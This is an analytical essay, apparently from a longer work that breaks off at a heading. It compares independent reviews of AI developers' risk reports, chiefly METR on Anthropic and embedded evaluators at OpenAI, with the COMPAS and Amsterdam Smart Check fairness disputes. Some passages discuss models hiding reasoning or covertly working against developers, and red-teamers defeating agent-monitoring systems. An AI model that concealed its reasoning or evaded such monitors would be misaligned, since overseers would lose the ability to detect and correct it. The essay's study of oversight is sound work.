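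Both reviews accepted Anthropic's conclusion about the level of risk but doubted some of the arguments for it. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) rated 16 claims, agreeing with 14 and "mostly" agreeing with the other two: that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, and that it was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

Anthropic argued that a model planning to deceive people on a complex task would show this in the reasoning it writes out as it works. METR's main objection was that Opus 4 might act on a bad goal by something like instinct, without ever writing it out, and that Anthropic's tests might not detect this. METR considered this unlikely, partly because Opus 4 had limited abilities, so the objection only slightly reduced its confidence in the conclusion.

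The agreement between the two reviews is weaker evidence than it looks, because METR read a draft of the internal review while preparing its own. METR also gave Anthropic feedback before either side published. An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed 3 and 9. Some of the final 12 were new, so more than 11 of the original 23 were gone. METR says that Anthropic had addressed many of them by improving its report, which is what a review should achieve. But the published disagreements alone understate how far apart the two sides were at first.

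METR also compared the full report with the public version and told readers that Anthropic had made fairly small cuts, mostly to technical details of how it trains its models. METR judged the cuts reasonable. It asked Anthropic to summarise one removed passage, on how much more capable Opus 4 was than an earlier model, and Anthropic added some information. However, METR was relying on Anthropic's good faith, and it acknowledged that its methods would not work against a developer that tried to game the review.

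### The survey of 16 employees

METR and Anthropic disagreed more seriously in May 2026, over the part of Anthropic's February risk report about the danger that a model could automate research in AI or in other fields where faster progress could be catastrophic. Anthropic argued that the risk was very low because Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of the company's entry-level researchers. The model had scored close to the maximum on most of Anthropic's standard tests, so they no longer helped to support this argument, and Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff.

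The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. Five participants first gave answers that implied a higher risk than Anthropic's conclusion allowed. Anthropic contacted them again and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different standard, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

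METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* reports that one of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic counted the missing answer as a no and told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different".

| | Under 50% chance | Higher answer | No direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| After Anthropic's follow-up, by METR's count | 15 | 0 | 1 |
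| As Anthropic's wording implied | 16 | 0 | 0 |

The missing answer matters less than the options Anthropic offered. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so the result would have looked the same whether all 16 employees put the chance at 40 per cent or at 1 per cent. A 40 per cent chance is below even, but it is not very low. METR recommended adding an option such as "under 1 per cent", or letting people write in any figure.

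Contacting only the people who gave high answers can also bias a survey, even if nobody puts pressure on them. Suppose eight employees think the model could do the job, eight think it couldn't, and two in each group misread the question and give the opposite answer. The first count would still be eight against eight, because the mistakes cancel out. If the company then checks only the answers that imply high risk, it will correct two of them, and the count will become six against ten. Checking everyone would restore it to eight against eight. METR treated the follow-ups as a minor problem. It had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, although it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

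The wording of the survey may have pushed answers in the same direction. Anthropic told employees at the start of the survey that it would use the results to decide whether the model had reached ASL-4, a level in the company's safety policy that calls for stronger precautions. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR also doubted that employees could judge such things accurately, because it had found in trials of AI's effect on programmers' productivity that people's impressions were unreliable.

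This could all be true without anyone at Anthropic meaning to mislead, since unconscious bias could affect how people word a question and which surprising answers they check. But the same survey could come from people who were short of time and had little experience designing questionnaires.

### Why METR accepted the conclusion

METR agreed that the risk was very low, but for largely different reasons. It had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated much of a dangerous field of research. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's original report.

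Months of safe public use can show that the release turned out well, but Anthropic did not have that evidence when it released the model. METR's agreement therefore does not show that Anthropic had good enough grounds at the time. A company that releases a model on weak evidence may be taking a risk it does not understand, even if it turns out to be right about the model.

METR also found a gap in Anthropic's argument, which had tried to rule out full automation of research. METR pointed out that progress could still speed up enormously if AI wrote all the code, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose what to study. METR marked itself "uncertain" on whether ruling out full automation was enough to call the risk low.

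METR sent Anthropic its draft objections in March and a draft review in April. Anthropic agreed to correct its report, so METR wrote one review of the original version and another that anticipated the corrections. The second omitted the complaint about the missing answer and a smaller one that Anthropic had left out the word "modest" when describing the improvements to the model's tools. METR published both reviews and advises readers to use the review of the original. Publishing both lets outsiders see which criticisms Anthropic had answered, whereas for the 2025 report METR had given only the number of issues in its earlier draft.

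At this stage Anthropic could still veto publication of the review, but it did not do so and removed nothing. METR was free to say that it was reviewing the report, so people would have noticed if no review had appeared. A reviewer might still soften its criticism to avoid a veto, and outsiders would have no way of knowing. If METR softened its criticism, it can't have done so by much, since the published review says that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate for its main conclusion.

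### Anthropic's public and private figures

By August the argument had shifted from full automation to acceleration, the possibility METR had raised in May. Anthropic's safety policy includes an early-warning threshold for progress that AI has sped up. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published that month, covered unreleased models as well as public ones. It also included Claude's review of one of its assessments of the risk from models like Claude.

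Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version METR read was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, which the company thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

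The public statement was consistent with the estimate of 1.97, which is below 2. But if the errors in such an estimate followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3, there would be about a 46 per cent chance that the true figure was above 2. Anthropic's belief that its estimate was probably too high would reduce that chance, but it would still be higher than a reader would guess from "not yet".

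In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Anthropic also privately described exceeding a factor of two as "plausible". The two organisations seem to have read the evidence similarly, and the bigger gap was between what Anthropic wrote privately and what it told the public.

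Five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on its observations of current models. Its policy allows either basis. Anthropic could therefore reach the conclusion METR had called plausible without conceding that its own August report had been wrong about the models it had then.

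The timing is only weak evidence that METR's review prompted the announcement. Anthropic was collecting its own data over the same months, and it had good reason to correct a doubtful statement even without outside criticism, because a company that misleads investors in a securities filing can face lawsuits.

### How much faster Anthropic is improving its models

METR published a longer study on the same day as its November review. METR staff studied Anthropic's records from 12 August to 29 October, doing the work of about two and a half full-time employees. They interviewed about 15 people and examined test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI inside the company. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the figure were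 nearer 1.3 or 3, and not everyone on the team agreed with the central estimate.

Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny reports that since October 2025 the scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other assumptions, such as how task difficulty is distributed, estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

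The estimated speedup also depends on the baseline. Suppose a developer normally gains 10 points a year, gained only 8 a year during a slow period, and now gains 15. It is improving about 1.9 times as fast as in the slow period but only 1.5 times as fast as normal. Brinsa notes that Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which could exaggerate the increase. When METR included models from other developers, its estimate fell to 1.4. METR said this could be because the earlier figures for Anthropic's models were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

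Anthropic based the factor of two in its August report on a comparison with how fast its research would go without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), whereas METR based its own factor of two on a comparison of Anthropic's recent progress with its earlier progress. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

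If the rate of progress rose from 1 to 2, that estimate would attribute 0.8 of the increase to AI, so the rate without AI's added help would be 1.2. That help would therefore have sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7 (2 divided by 1.2). AI's full effect would be larger because it was already helping in the earlier period, but this calculation doesn't show whether it reached 2. METR's headline estimate therefore does not by itself contradict what Anthropic said in August. The private wording of Anthropic's report is stronger evidence that the public version was too reassuring.

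Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarized the study in one line, reporting that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. It gave no range and did not mention that the estimate applied to well-specified tasks.

### Fewer powers over the text but more redactions

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff were getting access similar to that of employees. Anthropic said evaluators should have expertise and should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. It also named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, which makes them embedded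 evaluators.

Anthropic also gave up its veto over METR's reports but kept the right to redact certain confidential passages. The French journalist Boero (2026) wrote in the headline of *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the company would be unable to silence the evaluators. Three weeks later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which explains that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative.

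A review published between those two events followed the older terms. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), all METR staff members, relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's August report and described their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have blocked the review or cut any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers made minor changes after hearing from Anthropic and kept all their conclusions.

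METR used a different arrangement for its earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR gave each company a private report. The companies could then approve which unpublished evidence METR disclosed, but METR says they had no editorial control over the public report.

| METR's review | Main evidence | Company's power over the text | What the company removed |
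|---|---|---|---|
| Automated research at Anthropic, May 2026 | Risk report, survey questions and written answers from Anthropic | Veto and redaction | Nothing |
| AI agents at four companies, 2026 | Tests of internal models and unpublished company evidence | Approval of unpublished evidence | Nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where METR noted it |
| Misalignment at Anthropic, October 2026 | Internal version of the August risk report | Veto and redaction | Nothing |
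| Acceleration at Anthropic, November 2026 | Eleven weeks of internal data and about 15 interviews | Redaction only | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic removed the most when it had the least formal power over the text, probably because METR had seen far more confidential material. A reviewer who studies how a company trains its unreleased models could reveal many more trade secrets than one who reads only a finished report. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of how much a company interferes with its reviewers, since a company could reduce it to zero by showing them nothing sensitive.

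Anthropic said its cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The concern is reasonable in a study of how to speed up AI research, because details that would convince a sceptic might also help a competitor. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to Brinsa. He added that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

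METR could tell readers where the redactions mattered, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. But it said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second reader would be most useful for evidence of that kind. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) regretted a redaction in METR's discussion of what might slow further acceleration. On that question, outsiders have to trust METR's interpretation much as they previously had to trust Anthropic's.

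Even METR had limited access. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received permission to try the unreleased models, so it worked from records and interviews. In May, it had been able to weigh its own tests and months of public experience against Anthropic's weak survey. No such outside evidence exists for a model that only Anthropic's employees have used.

Anthropic's managers also decided to arrange these reviews. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of its directors, could have requested its own external review of the August report but had not, as Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

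### OpenAI's four embedded assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September 2026 to match Anthropic's commitment to embed evaluators and give them employee-level access. On 16 November, the company signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI gives each assessor the access it considers necessary for a particular study, rather than general access to the company.

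Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They will study whether training gave models a reason to work covertly against their developers, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether any model has attempted it inside the company, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards models for successful results. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but it and OpenAI agreed on the run in advance. Even an excellent assessment could therefore miss a problem that arose in a different run.

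OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what OpenAI's staff tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Staff may already be guarded after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo could publish this if it found the gap in the system's logs, but if there were no logs, it would need OpenAI's confirmation. The rule guards against publishing gossip or an engineer's honest mistake, but it also gives OpenAI control over evidence that exists only in employees' memories. Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions, but readers wouldn't know whether OpenAI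 had suppressed an embarrassing fact or refused to confirm a false claim.

Goodfire works more like a contractor. Its researchers will examine the internal workings of OpenAI's models and help to find problems during training. Their findings are mainly for OpenAI's staff, although Goodfire will publish some. Mowshowitz cites a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. Refusing such an offer would show that Goodfire values its independence, but a firm that helps to fix a model may later be reluctant to find fault with the repair, a problem known in accountants' ethics rules as the self-review threat.

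Short, narrow assignments can still be useful. According to METR's list of updates, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks trying to defeat the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. A METR employee had spent three weeks doing the same at Anthropic in March, with a similar result. Such findings leave little room for interpretation, because the company can repeat the attack and see whether it works.

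### A government test of OpenAI's "Critical" rating

OpenAI rated its GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity risk, the highest level in its safety framework. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* and said its results supported that rating. Both models broke into the institute's most difficult simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

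The agreement is informative because the institute ran its own test instead of just reading OpenAI's argument. The test also had a clear criterion, which was whether the model could take over the network. METR's reviews of Anthropic involved much more judgment about whether indirect evidence was good enough.

The test was easier than a real attack because the models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up mistake gave the models more initial access than the institute intended. These conditions could make a model look more dangerous than it would be in practice. But the network was hardened and the institute had not planted any way in, so both models had to do original security research.

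OpenAI had already chosen the most severe rating, "Critical", though a company might be expected to play down the danger of its own product. That rating invites restrictions, but it can also advertise the model's abilities to security firms and governments, and understating the danger could have serious consequences if somebody later used the model in an attack. The case shows that a company and a public body can reach the same severe verdict, but it is little evidence of what would have happened if OpenAI had wanted a lower rating.

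### Position, method or access

METR had seen the survey questions and additional material from Anthropic, so differences in access can't explain the dispute in May. METR had more experience of measuring AI's effects on people's work, and its later behaviour suggests that its method contributed to the disagreement. In October, Anthropic employees estimated in informal polls that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. It thus distrusted employees' estimates whether they made a model look weak or powerful. A reviewer who simply wanted to find danger would have given the polls more weight.

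Anthropic's position may still have influenced how it designed the survey. An internal review of the February report, which Anthropic gave to METR as confidential evidence, could help settle this. If Anthropic's reviewers raised the same objections to the survey as METR, then working for the company did not stop them from seeing the problem, and their objections may have been overruled or misunderstood. If they missed objections that METR considered significant, working for Anthropic would be a more likely explanation, although they might also have known less about surveys.

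The argument about the factor of two is harder to interpret because it is not clear which answer suited Anthropic or METR, so an outsider can't say which would have been biased. A company selling shares benefits from evidence that it is progressing quickly. But crossing the early-warning threshold brings more demanding safety work and strengthens the case for slowing AI development, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for in September. METR raises money to study risks such as AI that speeds up its own development, and critics question its independence from the companies it studies.

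METR has accepted Anthropic's overall judgment of the risk in the 2025 pilot, in May and again in November. If the risk was low each time, a strict reviewer and a lenient one would both have agreed. Readers can therefore learn more from these reviews about how closely METR examines evidence than about whether it would contradict Anthropic on a dangerous model. Anthropic also volunteered for the reviews, and companies with more to hide may not.

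METR's study of four companies covered more developers and surveyed 349 technical staff about how they use AI, far more than Anthropic's 16. But METR was still the reviewer, so any habit of leniency or severity would affect all four results. A better comparison would have several reviewers assess the same file. Anthropic could give the same unredacted section to METR and another of Anthropic's outside evaluators, and collect both verdicts before either discussed a draft with the company. Readers could then compare how much the two outsiders disagreed with each other and how much METR disagreed with Anthropic.

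## Affected people and their advocates as reviewers

METR and Anthropic both asked whether a risk was low, and argued about the quality of the evidence. People affected by an AI system, and the campaigners and journalists who support them, sometimes accept the developer's figures but still call the system inadequate because they judge it by a different standard. One such dispute began in 2016 over software that some American courts used to predict who would commit another crime.

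### ProPublica and Northpointe on the same scores

COMPAS, software developed by Northpointe (now equivant), gives each defendant a risk score from 1 to 10. Broward County in Florida used the scores to help decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, obtained two years of scores through a public records request and checked whether police arrested those defendants again within two years.

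The table comes from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. It covers 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants, and "higher risk" means any score of 5 or more.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Of those who did not reoffend, share with a higher-risk score | 45% | 23% |
| Of those who reoffended, share with a low score | 28% | 48% |
| Of those with a higher-risk score, share who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

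ProPublica concluded from the first two rows that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe relied on the third row, which shows that a higher-risk score meant roughly the same thing for both groups. equivant's *Response to ProPublica* objects that the journalists ignored the groups' different base rates, the share of each group that reoffends. Northpointe used ProPublica's dataset for its reply, and ProPublica had itself published the figures in the third row, so the two sides mostly disagreed about which rows mattered.

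ProPublica's position affected which question it asked. A 2013 review of 19 risk tools found that most had been checked in only one or two American studies, often by the tools' own developers. Sarah Desmarais, who worked on the review, told ProPublica that she could find no substantial body of American research on whether such scores were racially biased.

### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that this kind of conflict is unavoidable when base rates differ. For any group,

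FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

The symbols mean:

- *p*, the base rate: the share of the group that reoffends.
- FPR, the false-positive rate: among people who do not reoffend, the share whom the tool labels high risk.
- FNR, the false-negative rate: among people who reoffend, the share whom the tool labels low risk.
- PPV, the positive predictive value: among people whom the tool labels high risk, the share who reoffend.

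An example with two groups of 1,000 people, and a tool with a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in both, shows where the formula comes from.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 (*p* = 50%) | 400 (*p* = 40%) |
| Reoffenders labelled high risk (60% of them) | 300 | 240 |
| Everyone labelled high risk, if 60% of them reoffend | 500 | 400 |
| False alarms | 200 | 160 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 600 |
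| False-positive rate | 40% | 26.7% |

In both groups, the tool catches the same share of reoffenders and its label is equally reliable. Yet a person who would never reoffend is one and a half times as likely to be labeled high risk in group A as in group B. Group A has more reoffenders, so the tool labels more of its members high risk, and the resulting false alarms are spread among fewer people who would not reoffend.

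The tool's developer could lower group A's false-positive rate to 26.7 per cent, but only with a trade-off. If the high-risk label stayed equally reliable for both groups, the tool would have to miss 60 per cent of group A's reoffenders instead of 40. If it kept catching the same share of them, 69 per cent of the people it labels high risk in group A would reoffend, compared with 60 per cent in group B, so the label would mean different things in the two groups. The trade-off disappears only if both groups reoffend at the same rate or the tool makes no false alarms.

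Different base rates explain only part of the gap in the COMPAS figures. The false-positive rate for Black defendants was 1.9 times the rate for white defendants. In Chouldechova's formula, the difference in base rates contributes a factor of about 1.6. COMPAS also correctly flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders, which contributes another factor of 1.4. The label was slightly more reliable for Black defendants, which reduces the gap a little.

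### What each side had at stake

Northpointe's customers were courts and the agencies that work with them. A judge doesn't yet know whether a defendant will reoffend, and so needs to know how reliable the score is. If a high score meant a 70 per cent chance of reoffending for one race and 50 per cent for another, the judge would have to consider the defendant's race to interpret it. It is therefore sensible for a vendor to promise that its scores are equally reliable for every race.

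A defendant who is not going to reoffend is concerned instead with the chance of being jailed because of a false alarm, and ProPublica measured something close to that. Each side chose the measure that mattered most to the people it served, and each measure also happened to support the conclusion that suited that side.

The two standards conflict mathematically, but choosing which one a court should give up takes more than arithmetic. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". The choice also depends on how the court uses the score. If a high score leads to a stricter penalty, a false alarm does serious harm, but if it leads to help with staying out of trouble, people the tool wrongly labels low risk may lose out.

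Both measures have weaknesses that their supporters tend to pass over. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) points out that a group's false-positive rate can fall without any benefit to the people wrongly detained. In the example above, suppose police arrested another 250 members of group A, none of whom would reoffend and all of whom the tool labelled low risk. The 200 false alarms would now be spread over 750 harmless people, so the rate would drop to 26.7 per cent and the gap between the groups would vanish.

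The weakness in Northpointe's measure is that it counts a new arrest as reoffending. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same behaviour, a score can predict arrests equally well for both groups and still exaggerate how many crimes Black defendants will commit. The base rates that Northpointe accused ProPublica of ignoring would then partly reflect how police make arrests.

### An error that both sides missed

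Three years later, *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) identified a mistake in the data that both sides had used. ProPublica had correctly kept people who had not reoffended only if it could follow them for two years, but it kept people who had reoffended even if COMPAS had scored them too recently for that. As a result, the dataset contained 998 reoffenders too many, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36 to 45 per cent.

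The correction does not change ProPublica's main finding, because the false-positive rate depends only on people who did not reoffend. It slightly weakens Northpointe's case. The share of people with higher-risk scores who reoffended falls from 63 to 55 per cent for Black defendants and from 59 to 49 per cent for white defendants, so the scores were less reliable than either side had thought and the gap between the groups was a little wider.

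Letting anyone check ProPublica's work was more useful here than having an opponent check it. Northpointe had a strong motive to find errors and analysed the same files, but it missed this error. Two criminal justice academics and a court administrator, who wrote another defence of COMPAS, missed it too. Barenstein, an economist at the Federal Trade Commission who did this work independently of his job, found it because ProPublica had published its data.

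ProPublica had also reported that Black defendants were 45 per cent more likely to get a higher score than white defendants with similar ages, criminal records and later offences. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* challenges this finding. Its researchers tried to reconstruct parts of Northpointe's secret formula and found that, after allowing for the unusual way it seems to handle age, the score does not necessarily depend on race. The paper also suggests that COMPAS scores may often be miscalculated, and a defendant with a wrong score has a grievance under either side's definition of fairness.

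### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare model

Amsterdam's city government knew about these arguments when, in 2019, it began designing Smart Check, a model meant to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation. MIT Technology Review, the investigative group Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw jointly investigated the project, and their account also appeared as the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

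Investigators in Amsterdam can demand an applicant's bank records and visit their home unannounced. More than half of their investigations of applications found no wrongdoing. The city hoped a model would flag fewer people than its caseworkers did and be right more often. It trained the model, Smart Check, on about 3,400 past investigations and gave it 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, but not gender, nationality or age. Staff still investigated each flagged application and decided the outcome.

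The city's team tested the first version in 2022 and found that it wrongly flagged applicants with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. How bad the model looked depended on the measure. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives four for the original model:

| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
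|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone flagged | 33.3% | 39.6% |

The first three rows suggest that the model was unfair to non-Dutch applicants, and the last that it was unfair to Dutch ones. Chouldechova's formula explains this conflict by the two groups' different base rates. The figures imply that about 60 per cent of the non-Dutch applicants in these data needed investigating, compared with 47 per cent of the Dutch. Those base rates are doubtful, because they came from staff judgments that the city admitted were subjective.

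Amsterdam chose to equalise the measure in the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It rejected the measure in the last row, the closest to Northpointe's standard, because it thought that measure put too much weight on the model's efficiency. So the owner of a system does not always pick the measure that makes the system look best. Amsterdam had good reason to worry about false accusations. In 2021, the Dutch government fell over a child benefits scandal in which the authorities had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud.

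The team then changed how much weight the model gave to different past cases. Among applications that had deserved investigation, those from people with non-Western nationalities now counted for less and those from people with Western nationalities for more. Among the rest, the weights changed in the opposite direction. This nearly closed the gap the city was targeting. But the gap in the last row grew, and so did one the city had not examined, between full-time parents and other applicants.

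### What the advisers approved and the recipients rejected

The consulting firm Deloitte, the city's data protection officer and the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission all approved Smart Check, but the Participation Council did not. The council, which advised the city on welfare, had up to 15 members, including people on benefits and representatives of interest groups. City staff presented Smart Check to it in late 2021. In March 2022, after two more meetings, the council told the city to stop the project.

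According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the council objected that some of the variables, such as year of birth, were discriminatory. It also thought that processing so much personal data to catch a small share of irregular applications was disproportionate, and that the city was using algorithms on its citizens without enough openness or democratic control.

The city could address the first objection by removing age and other variables, and it did, but better test results could not answer the second. Caseworkers flagged about 70 in every 1,000 people for investigation, and by a rough estimate more than 35 of those investigations would have found nothing wrong. A perfect model would have spared those 35 or so people an investigation, but only by scoring all 1,000. The city wanted to avoid the needless investigations, while the council was concerned that 1,000 people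 would be put under suspicion when about 30 had done anything wrong. They could agree on these numbers and still disagree about whether the city should go ahead.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have accepted the project because its members felt too strongly about the benefits system. He may have been right. A reviewer who rejects a project in principle will give the same verdict however good the model is, so the verdict is weak evidence about the model. The approvals were limited in a similar way, because if the city asks an adviser whether it is handling data properly, the adviser can honestly say yes without considering whether the city should build the model at all.

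Hans de Zwart, a university researcher and former head of the digital-rights group Bits of Freedom, also advised the city. He told officials that equal treatment of migrants overall would not guarantee equal treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in particular neighbourhoods, and that such biases would be hard to detect. More fundamentally, he objected to judging people by data about other people's past behaviour. In November 2023 he recommended that the city stop using the model.

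### The pilot and its end

In 2023 the city piloted Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications. The first test had found bias against migrants, but in the pilot the model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. The Participation Council had still been right to fear discrimination, and women were 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged.

Accounts of the model's accuracy conflict. The joint investigation found that Smart Check flagged more people than before and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed a check. On openresearch.amsterdam, the city says that the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the test for bias was inconclusive. The sources also disagree on whether caseworkers screened the same applications as the model during the pilot. If they did not, as Lighthouse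 Reports maintains, neither side had a proper comparison. Each account favors the conclusion one would expect from its source, but the journalists' version deserves more weight because they published the underlying totals.

In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the project, and the city council endorsed his decision in April 2024. De Koning had wanted another year of testing, but could not "definitely" say that the model did not discriminate. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on Deloitte's contract.

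Stopping the model did not end the discrimination, because the work went back to caseworkers. The city's own tests had shown that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often than others. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, called stopping the model "a bit like no decision". Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council replied that recipients had always said the existing system was discriminatory. Groot Wassink held the new system to a much stricter standard than the old one, perhaps because he would have had to answer personally for a biased algorithm, but nobody had to answer for the caseworkers' habits.

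The Participation Council did not last much longer than the model. The city abolished it in January 2024 because an evaluation had found that the arrangement was not working properly (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). There is no evidence that its opposition to Smart Check was the reason. The city paid the council's members an allowance and could remove them at will, but this dependence did not stop them from opposing a project that its officials were proud of.

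The city's public description of the model is more flattering than the results. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, which the city last changed in September 2025, marks Smart Check as out of use. It still lists as advantages that the model judges applications better than staff do and treats most groups more equally.

### Advocates' own biases

Advocates have incentives too. A striking case attracts readers and donors but may be unrepresentative. *Machine Bias*, published by ProPublica, opened with Brisha Borden, a Black teenager whom COMPAS rated high risk and who was not charged with a new crime, and Vernon Prater, a white man whom it rated low risk and who later burgled a warehouse. ProPublica's own tables contain 532 Black defendants who got low scores and reoffended, and 349 white defendants who got higher-risk scores and did not. A writer could easily have chosen a pair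 from these groups to suggest the opposite. The tables support ProPublica's claim in a way the pair does not, because they show that the errors it described were much more common.

Reporters also choose which systems to investigate. *Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm* (2025), the Rainforest Journalism Fund's project page for the Amsterdam story, acknowledges that earlier reporting had covered the worst uses of this technology. Lighthouse Reports had investigated welfare algorithms in five European countries and found evidence of discrimination. Those findings are alarming, but these cases are not a representative sample, and neither are leaks from inside companies.

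Money and mission can both give a reviewer reason to find fault. The Pulitzer Center lists the Amsterdam investigation under its AI Accountability Network and asks readers for donations to support such work. A finding of no bias would make a duller story. De Zwart helped to found the Racism and Technology Center and sits on its board, according to PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers. Like a paid auditor who has to condemn a client, someone in that position might find it awkward to clear a welfare algorithm of racial bias.

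The Amsterdam reporting, however, appears fair to the city. The reporters described the city's precautions at length, confirmed that its correction had worked in testing, and reported that human caseworkers were biased as well. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) credits the city with noble intentions. The reporters also found a higher rate of wrongful flags among applicants with children, which the city had not looked for. An advocate's motive to keep looking can be useful if others can check the findings.

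Limited access to data is a more ordinary source of error. ProPublica had to match scores to criminal records by name and date of birth, and found mistakes in 3.75 per cent of a sample of 400. Privacy law prevented Lighthouse Reports from seeing individual applicants' records, so it designed tests for the city to run, and the city returned only totals. Lighthouse Reports acknowledges that the city could in theory have supplied false numbers, but saw no sign of this. It was more concerned that the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results.

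### How affected people's ratings differ from other people's

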